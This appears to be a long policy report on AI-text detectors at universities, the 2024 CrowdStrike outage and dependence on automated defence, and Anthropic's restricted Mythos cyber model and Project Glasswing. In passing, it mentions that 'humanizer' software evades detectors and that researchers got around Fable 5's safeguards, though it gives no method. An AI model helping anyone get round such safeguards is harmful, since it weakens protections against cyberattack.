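The best-known evidence against detectors is now more than three years old. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people wrote for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

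Liang and colleagues attributed the false flags to low perplexity, since people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words, which makes their text more predictable. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. After these edits, the share flagged as AI-written fell to about 12%.

The 61% figure still appears in arguments about current software, including Aformeziem's commentary on British universities, *Catching the wrong students*. It is a poor guide to that software because the sample was small and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

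Many free tools are still very unreliable. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on academic papers that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from 0% to 100% of the papers. They also tested versions of the same papers that professional human editors had corrected. The editing raised one detector's error rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%, so paying for a human editor could make a student either more or less likely to be wrongly flagged.

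Commercial detectors do much better than open-source ones. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on a University of Chicago study, reports near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages that established writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. Pangram and GPTZero could still wrongly flag up to about 0.6% of such passages, because a sample of 495 is too small to rule that out.

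*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that leaves less room for doubt. Of 9,687 human-written documents in English, Pangram flagged none, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon, given a simple prompt, flagged one. Each caught about 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but Gemini did about as well. As recently as January 2026, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, dismissed as unreliable the practice of asking a language model whether AI wrote a text, which was fair for the older models.

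None of these tests included Turnitin's detector, which was used in most of the university cases below. Turnitin has said that its tool noticeably disadvantages non-native speakers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). An independent test on students' essays would be more convincing than the company's own finding.

### Honest editing and disguised cheating

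Newer detectors rarely mistake purely human writing for AI, but many students now write with some help from AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013–15. Neither detector flagged any of the originals. The researchers then asked an AI model to improve the prose, and Pangram flagged 64% of the new versions and GPTZero 38%.

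Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the university's rules. AI had rewritten the prose, and the researchers' prompt allowed more than grammar corrections. But a flag can't show whether the student had permission or whose ideas are in the essay. Where a university lets students use AI to polish their English, a student can be wrongly accused even when the detector correctly identifies AI-rewritten text.

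A student who wants to cheat can run an AI-written essay through a "humanizer", software that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. After Karr and colleagues did this, the two detectors caught at most about 4% of the AI versions. Students may not need special software. When Epoch AI gave a language model five samples of a writer's work and asked it to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10–18% of the results.

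### Why a small error rate can produce many false accusations

Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays, and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others makes

0.90 × 100 + 0.02 × 900 = 90 + 18 = 108 accusations

Eighteen of these, or one in six, are false. The chance that an accusation is false depends on how many students cheat as well as on the detector, as the table shows.

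| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Share of these caught | Share of human essays flagged | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | Fewer than 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90% | 2% | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 61% | 90 | 549 | 86% |
| 10 | 90% | 2% | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 500 | 90% | 2% | 450 | 10 | 2% |
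| 100 | 4% | 2% | 4 | 18 | 82% |

The first row uses Gemini's error rate from the test by Desai and colleagues, and the fourth uses the average from 2023. In the last row, every cheat uses a humanizer. The detector flags more than four honest students for each cheat it catches, even though it flags honest students at the same rate as in the second row.

Cheating may be common enough to make most accusations correct, but nobody knows how much AI use breaks the rules. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* gives a figure for all AI use and notes that a high score could reflect use that the student disclosed. Even if cheating is common, each essay by an honest student still has a 2% chance of being falsely flagged.

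A student who writes 40 essays over a degree has a 55% chance of at least one false flag if the detector's error rate is 2%, and a 0.4% chance if it is 0.01%. These figures assume that errors are independent from one essay to the next, but in practice false flags probably fall repeatedly on students whose style resembles a chatbot's. Aformeziem describes a British student with autism whose university accused, penalized and then cleared them. The same software had also flagged an earlier essay, which turned out to be entirely the student's own work.

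### What universities did with the scores

Turnitin warned universities that its reports could be wrong and that they should not punish a student because of a score alone, but some did. In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) investigated Australian Catholic University for the broadcaster ABC. Internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated", but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating.

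One of the accused was Madeleine, a final-year nursing student. The university took six months to clear her, and until then her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this is partly why she missed out on a graduate job. Turnitin scored a paramedic student's essay as 84% AI, and he handed over dozens of pages of evidence in response. When he asked for the university's evidence, staff sent him his own essay without the highlighting.

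The university says it immediately dismissed any case that rested only on the detector. Emails and documents that the ABC obtained suggest staff regularly relied on it alone. The university knew about problems with the tool for more than a year before dropping it in March 2025.

Washington State University also had a rule against relying on the score alone. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026), Davis, a vice provost, reported that 33% of the university's hearings about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended with the student cleared because staff had submitted a score with no other evidence. Staff had ignored the rule in those cases, though some of the students may still have used AI. Accusing a student on the basis of a score alone is a form of moral hazard, because the teacher risks little and the student suffers most of the harm if the accusation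 is wrong.

The university had scanned 148,547 pieces of work in the autumn of 2024. Davis calculated that an error rate of 1%, the low end of Turnitin's estimate, would have produced about 1,485 false flags in that one term. The true number would be lower if AI had written many of those assignments.

Courts and ombudsmen have mostly objected to the way universities handled the scores. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) describes a first-year student on a programme for autistic students at Adelphi University in New York, whose history essay Turnitin scored as 100% AI. He submitted results from two other detectors that classified it as human-written, but the university found him responsible, and the same official who had decided the case rejected his appeal. A court annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university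 to clear his record. In July 2025, the higher education ombudsman for England and Wales published four cases about AI accusations, and it had upheld three of the complaints at least partly. In one case, a panel had treated a student's use of Google to find synonyms as an admission of using AI. The ombudsman chose which cases to publish, so they don't show how often universities get such decisions wrong.

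### Switching the detectors off

The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using Turnitin's detector in September 2025, and the University of Cape Town followed in October. Washington State cancelled its contract in February 2026. Universities also leave for reasons other than accuracy. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026) reports that the University of Southampton is leaving Turnitin altogether over fears that the company might use students' work to train AI, which Turnitin denies.

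Some of these decisions relied on old evidence. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 to support its claim that detectors are unreliable. Universities were giving up on detectors just as the best ones were becoming very accurate. But better accuracy wouldn't have solved the problems with permitted editing and humanizers, and it might have made staff even more willing to treat a score as proof.

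Switching off the software also doesn't stop teachers from suspecting students. Davis cites research in which even human experts mistook at least 4% of human texts for AI writing. If an expert with that error rate caught 90% of the AI-written essays in the example above, 36 of the 126 accusations would be false, twice as many as with the 2% detector. Removing a detector therefore protects honest students only if the university also stops punishing students on suspicion.

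Some staff at Washington State University wanted to keep Turnitin's AI detector. A post in the Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) complained that the university had cancelled it mid-term without consulting them. Some teachers had used a high score as a reason to look more closely, for example by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. Bassett and colleagues object that this invites confirmation bias, because a teacher who already suspects a student will notice the differences and overlook the similarities. The University of Melbourne, which kept the detector, tells critics that high scores don't automatically lead to allegations.

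### Did detectors delay better assessment?

A university can instead set work that doesn't require a detector. The University of New England (UNE) in Australia now lets students use AI freely in "learning tasks" and checks what they know in "assurance tasks" under controlled conditions. It turned off Turnitin's AI indicator in February 2026, explaining that the new system didn't need it. The University of Sydney has a similar "two-lane" approach.

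Detection is far cheaper than talking to every student. At Pangram's list price, scanning the 148,547 pieces of work that Washington State checked in one term would cost about $56,000, if they were about as long as the documents Desai and colleagues used. A five-minute conversation about each would take roughly 12,400 hours of staff time. Staff wouldn't need to check every assignment in a redesigned course, but supervised exams, staged drafts and oral questions all cost money. These are hardest to arrange in online courses, and according to the Washington State post, some programmes couldn't cut back on written work.

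Aformeziem argues that universities chose detection software because it seemed to spare them this expense. If so, detectors worked somewhat like the levees that let towns put off other ways of living with floods.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Aformeziem makes an argument about motives but gives no measurements. The dates fit, since Turnitin released its detector in 2023 and several universities were still urging or introducing new forms of assessment in 2025 and 2026. But universities change their courses slowly anyway, and tight budgets could explain the delay just as well. The University of New England redesigned its assessment while it still had the detector, so having one doesn't prevent reform. Washington State cancelled its detector first, in a memo that asked teachers to begin "the hard work of reengineering assessments". A fairer test would compare how soon similar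 universities with and without a detector changed their assessments.

Universities can drop a subscription to an AI-text detector much more easily than a town can remove a levee. Replacing the take-home essay is harder, because whole courses and staff workloads have depended on it since long before anyone sold a detector.

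## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and dependence on automated defence

A hospital depends much more heavily on its security software, and on the company behind it, than a university does on an AI-text detector. Switching off the detector removes one source of evidence about cheating, while a hospital that switches off its security software may lose its patient records to criminals. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Doan and Day (2024) in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*, but they included many that airlines, banks and hospitals could not do without.

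An ordinary software fault caused the outage, not a failure of AI. CrowdStrike's product uses AI to detect attacks, but the company describes the faulty part as "separate and distinct" from the AI. The outage is still a useful precedent for defensive AI, which Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage, because many organizations relied on an automated defence and had no substitute when it failed.

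### How one file crashed millions of computers

The product, called Falcon, watches a computer for signs of an attack and can block what it finds. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. Security companies want to run software there because, according to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), it can see activity across the whole computer, start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs, and resist attackers who try to disable it. But a failure in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas Windows can restart an ordinary program that fails.

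CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the software in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent small files describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. It did not release these files in stages, and customers had no similar control over them. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company designed them to respond to new threats at "operational speed".

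CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake in software released that February:

1. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. The tests used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. The first four rules sent to customers, in March and April, worked for the same reason.
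3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which needed a real value in the 21st field. An automatic checker approved it because the checker also assumed that there would be 21 values.
4. Falcon tried to read the missing value from beyond the end of its list. This happened in the kernel, so Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected computers that had been offline, but many others were already stuck in a restart loop or in recovery mode. Staff couldn't repair them over the internet and had to go to each one. At ten minutes a machine, 8.5 million repairs would take about 1.4 million hours. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines online and running Falcon was back to about 99% of its usual level.

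### What stopped working

Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports briefly shut down. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals by checking from outside whether their internet services responded. The study detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing health records and scans and for monitoring unborn babies. Among the hospital outages timed with one of the study's two methods, about 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days.

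Some of these disruptions may have had other causes, and the researchers could not tell whether staff found ways around them. But coincidence probably doesn't explain most of them, because failures in one type of connection to health records rose from about 6 a day to 128. The study did not measure harm to patients.

The most widely quoted loss estimate is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, counted only direct losses to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide total must have been higher. According to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), about a quarter of those companies were disrupted, including every airline among them. The airlines lost an average of $143 million each.

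Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion. Some claims have taken years to settle. In July 2026 United Airlines was suing one insurer, Homesite, for $5 million, which the airline says was the only unpaid share of its claim (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026).

These losses need to be weighed against the attacks that security software prevents. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the outage, reports that when an attack forces a hospital to work without its computers, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs $10 million. In the CrowdStrike outage, hospital organizations that lost their connection to health records got it back in a median of 5.1 hours. If security software cuts the yearly chance of a 24-day disruption by one percentage point, it prevents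 an average of 5.8 hours of disruption a year. On those figures, a hospital would be better off with the software even if an outage like this one happened every year.

But that comparison treats each hospital separately, and the outage hit hundreds on the same morning. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of losing their computers for a day in a given year. On average, ten lose a day each year, whether or not their failures are connected. If the failures are independent, more than 20 hospitals will almost never fail in the same year. If all the hospitals share one fault, none fail in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 fail together, with no working hospital nearby to take their patients. Levees change flood risk in the same way, replacing frequent small floods with a rare large one.

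### Changes since the outage

CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault within weeks by making Falcon check the length of its list. One of its vice presidents told Congress that it now sends detection rules to gradually larger groups of machines and can withdraw them if problems appear, SecurityWeek reported. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) says that by July 2025 Falcon could also detect repeated crashes and switch itself to a safe mode. Customers can now set different update schedules for test machines and critical ones, or stay on a particular set of rules. A hospital that keeps the same rules for long avoids bad updates but also misses new protection.

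Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. It also announced a tool for recovering machines that fail to start, according to CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows Kernel*.

Moving security software out of the kernel has taken much longer. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) said selected companies would get an early version of a platform for this in July 2025. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the platform became generally available on 17 November 2026, 28 months after the outage. CrowdStrike plans to support it in early 2027, but only to "augment" Falcon's protection in the kernel.

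The delay is partly a case of lock-in. CIO Dive reports that companies had to go through decades' worth of code to work out what their products needed from the kernel. Companies also have security reasons to keep their products there. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows expert, told CIO Dive that software outside the kernel may learn about a malicious program too late to stop it. Malware can also attack such software more easily. The new platform lets products outside the kernel block some kinds of activity, which should reduce the problem of late detection. CrowdStrike argues that attackers themselves get into the kernel through legitimate software, so defenders need to be there too.

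### Would defensive AI fail in the same way?

A small programming mistake became a worldwide outage because many important organizations used the same supplier, their computers all updated at once, and few of the organizations had a well-practised way of working without computers.

Nearly 60% of the 500 largest US companies were CrowdStrike customers, according to Fortune (2024). Defensive AI could become even more concentrated if many security products rely on the same few language models. A hospital and its bank might then buy from different companies without knowing that both products would fail together.

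Changing every system at once is easier to avoid, because an AI supplier can introduce a new model in stages. But AI systems that act on their own could all do the same harmful thing without any update. If thousands of companies received the same unusual but harmless file one morning, and their AI systems all tended to mistake it for an attack, those systems might all disconnect important machines within minutes.

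Fallbacks were already weak in 2024. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their computers, and that medical errors become more likely when they have to. AI could make this worse if people get out of practice at the work it takes over.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Buying AI from two companies helps less if their models have the same weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied language models' wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more choices per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared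 with 13% for random guessing.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also tended to share mistakes even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. Where the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake, which would affect the most accurate models most. Errors in the key are unlikely to explain all of the agreement, because Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions.

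Security software often has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a program is malicious. Two models that are both wrong then always agree, so the important question is how often they are wrong at the same time:

share of attacks that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two models each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second model misses half of the attacks that get past the first, 5% get past both. The second model still halves the number of missed attacks, but a buyer who assumed independence would expect a tenfold reduction.

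Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation gives some idea of how large the problem could be. Up to 20 imaginary employers each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but with the language models about 20% got none. Many of these were probably weak candidates whom any good model should reject, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap. But an attack that gets past one company's AI could also get past many others', because their models may make the same mistakes.

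How a company combines its models also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A security team that investigated whenever any model raised an alarm, instead of waiting for a majority, would catch more attacks but would also have to deal with every model's false alarms. None of these tests used security work, where attackers also deliberately look for weaknesses that several products share.

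### Do people lose the skill to take over?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a signal that needs further testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients.

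A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
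|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

Neither group showed a statistically significant difference between the first and last columns. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the final phase. They were also still learning, which could have hidden a decline.

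The two studies may be compatible. Budzyń and colleagues looked at unaided examinations during a period when the same doctors were using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian trial tested doctors once they no longer had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. If so, a security team that lost its AI might recover its skills, but they would be weakest just after the loss, when the team most needed them.

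Some loss of skill can be worth accepting. In one randomized trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of about 14 percentage points. If using AI raises the rate by 14 points when it is available and reliance on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it isn't, AI would have to be unavailable more than about 70% of the time to do more harm than good. This argument is much weaker for the experienced Norwegian doctors, who gained nothing measurable from AI. A doctor can usually postpone a colonoscopy until the system is working again, but in cybersecurity an attacker can wait for an outage, so averages can understate the harm.

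### Losing access

Defensive AI that runs on a supplier's computers can also stop working when those computers fail. Euronews reports that in 2025 a software flaw at SentinelOne, another security company, deleted network connections that its programs needed. In June that year, a cloud outage disrupted services at Google Cloud and Spotify. A company could therefore lose its AI because of a failure at a firm it has no contract with.

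Access can also depend on decisions by suppliers and governments. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. A supplier could also withdraw a model that companies already use, by choice or on a government's orders. Outages usually end within hours or days, and emergency procedures can get a company through a short one. A withdrawal could be permanent, so the company would need another product that it is able to switch to.

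### When dependence is the smaller risk

A defender might reply that relying on automated systems is safer than relying on people who are too slow. The programs Yosifovich warns about finish their harmful work before security software outside the kernel can react, and no human could react that fast either. If attackers use AI to find weaknesses and change their methods faster, waiting for a person to approve each response could leave more and more attacks unanswered. A team that kept its manual skills by refusing to use AI might then be independent but badly protected.

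This is a strong argument for letting software block a malicious program immediately, but a weaker one for making every other part of the defence equally fast. The update that caused the outage was meant to collect information about possible new attack methods, and nothing in CrowdStrike's account suggests it was urgent. Sending it to a small group first would probably have had little downside for customers.

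### Remedies and their costs

Even for an urgent update, a short first stage is probably worthwhile. Suppose a new attack reaches 1 in 100,000 unprotected machines every hour. If a supplier holds back an update from 8.5 million machines for four hours, the attack reaches about 340 of them. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 updates would crash every machine, an average of 850 crashes per update. If staging prevents nearly all of these crashes, a four-hour delay is worthwhile only if a successful attack does less than 2.5 times as much harm as a crash. An attack probably does more harm than that, so four hours is probably too long. A ten-minute delay is long enough to notice that computers are crashing, and it lets the attack reach only about 14 machines. It is therefore worthwhile unless an attack does more than about 60 times as much harm as a crash.

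Staging works less well for faults that nobody notices. If a new AI model is worse than the previous one at recognizing one kind of attack, no computers crash, and the first group of customers may report no problems until someone attacks them that way. So suppliers also need to test each new model against realistic attacks before releasing it.

A second supplier gives good protection against outages and faulty code, since a rival is unlikely to make the same programming mistake on the same day. If a hospital puts one product on half of its computers and another on the rest, and each product has an independent 1% chance of a major failure in a year, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01%. But the chance of losing at least half the computers rises from 1% to about 2%. The hospital also has to pay for staff who understand both products, and an attacker can get into the network through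 a weakness in either one. Running both products on every computer would catch more attacks, but a crash in either could stop all the computers.

Manual drills are most useful if they prepare people for work they could realistically do. Nurses can practise using paper records, and technicians can practise disconnecting a network and restoring machines in order of importance. Training a small team to match an AI system that watches thousands of computers would make less sense. Occasional practice may not preserve every skill. The doctors in Budzyń and colleagues' study were still doing some examinations without AI when their detection rate fell. Managers should therefore measure how well people perform in a drill instead of just recording that it took place.

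Companies can also limit what a defence may change without approval. An AI system might be allowed to disconnect a laptop immediately, because a person can easily reconnect it, but need approval to shut down a server that runs an intensive care unit. To guard against a mistake that affects many machines, a company with 5,000 computers could let the system disconnect up to 50 an hour before someone had to approve more. This limit would also slow the response to an attack that spread faster than that, so the company would need someone on duty at night who could raise it.

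## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing: who receives defensive AI first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. Anthropic said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. It gave the model to selected organizations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

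Bangkok's flood barriers kept the centre dry and left more water in the suburbs. A programme that protects some organizations from hackers could likewise lead hackers to attack others instead.

### From private preview to public release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (code that anyone may use and change). More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

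On 2 June the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included power, water and healthcare organizations, which the first group had mostly lacked.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners, but has extra safeguards. When a filter detects a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would sometimes flag harmless requests.

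On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both new models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that such a narrow weakness did not justify a recall. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that some US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 by then, while the company was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

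### Who asked for access

Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). European banking supervisors were among the most vocal. The Next Web reported that Germany's central bank argued European banks could not realistically test their defences against an attacker with Mythos unless they had it too. The central bank's chief banking supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged European governments to approach Anthropic or the United States directly, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*.

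British banks expected early access to Mythos. Bloomberg published *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) on 16 April, but GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reports that the banks were still waiting at the end of May. GARP also quotes a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, who said "banks of all sizes" were worried about access.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme that gives vetted security researchers and organizations a version of its GPT-5.5 model with fewer restrictions. It also wrote to the European Commission and EU governments to offer help, according to Payment Expert (2026).

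### How large an advance was Mythos?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and combined the results of about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The British government's AI Security Institute also called Mythos Preview "a step up" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

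The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and the organizations might have found many of the same flaws with older models if they had spent as much.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, got little from Mythos. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl was a hard test because other AI tools had already searched its code. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

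### Hidden trackers and visible locks

Economists have studied a similar problem with car theft. Lojack is a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998) that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so stealing any car became riskier, and most of the benefit went to people who had not bought the device. A steering lock may work differently, because a thief can see it and try another car.

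Glasswing's partners both repair shared software and strengthen their own networks. Repairing shared software is more like the hidden tracker, because even a clinic that has never heard of Glasswing benefits when it installs the update. Strengthening one company's network is more like the steering lock, since attackers who fail there can target someone else.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, half on large organizations and half on small ones. They succeed 10% of the time against large organizations and 20% against small ones. AI then helps the large organizations cut the attackers' success rate against them to 2%.

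| | Break-ins at large organizations | Break-ins at small organizations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Large organizations improve, attackers don't move | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Large organizations improve, 300 attempts move to small ones | 4 | 160 | 164 |
| 300 attempts move, but shared fixes cut the success rate against small organizations to 12% | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The total rises above its original level if more than about 222 of the 500 attempts on large organizations move to small ones. In the last row, small organizations are slightly better off than before, but they would be slightly worse off with a success rate of 13%.

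Break-ins also differ in how much harm they do. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Preventing one such attack could outweigh the harm from many extra break-ins at small firms, but those firms would still be worse off.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Shared fixes protect small organizations only if somebody writes them. Anthropic has used Mythos and other Claude models to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities, including many projects maintained by volunteers. It published an update in May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), and has since kept a running count (Anthropic, 2026). The security firm Trail of Bits publishes figures for a similar effort.

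| Programme | Flaws reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, serious flaws only, May 2026 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Anthropic, all flaws, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits, all reports, August 2026 | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |

In May Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. The share of flaws fixed was no higher in November, although new reports had kept arriving, some of them recently. It will never reach 100%. Nobody outside Anthropic had checked 3,225 of the reports before they went out, and maintainers may reasonably decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing. Anthropic may also miss unannounced fixes.

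In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the early figures. He complained that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, which will let outsiders confirm later that it hasn't changed the record, but they can't judge most of the findings today.

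Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, or about 7.5 each, so a volunteer who fixed that many one at a time at that pace would need about 15 weeks. Other companies are searching the same code, and a message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026) quotes a warning that a popular project can get five different descriptions of one flaw in a week. Anthropic also sent many reports that duplicated one another, which is partly why it lowered its totals in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

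Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster. Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) also found no sign of a bottleneck at the large companies in Glasswing. The study compared 13 Glasswing members with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules barred throughout. Relative to the Chinese firms, the members published about 120% more flaws, or 36 extra per member each month. They took no longer to fix the flaws that outsiders reported, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

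It is hard to say how much of that increase Mythos caused, because Anthropic chose the members and large Western companies may have been spending more on other AI tools at the same time. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the members' increase was only about 40%. That comparison had to stop at the end of May, before the June expansion, so it may have missed much of the effect.

### Who installs the fixes

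A hospital remains exposed until somebody installs the fix its supplier has published. Mosk found that distributors of Linux, an open-source operating system, passed on half of the fixes within a day, as they had before. The study has no data on when users installed them.

Delay in installing a fix is dangerous because the published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Mosk cites research in which attacks on a flaw sometimes increased by several orders of magnitude after it became public. Suppose attackers start using a flaw a week after the fix appears. A bank that installs the fix within three days is safe, but a clinic that takes 60 days is exposed for 53. If the attackers would never have found the flaw themselves, the clinic would have been safer if nobody had discovered it.

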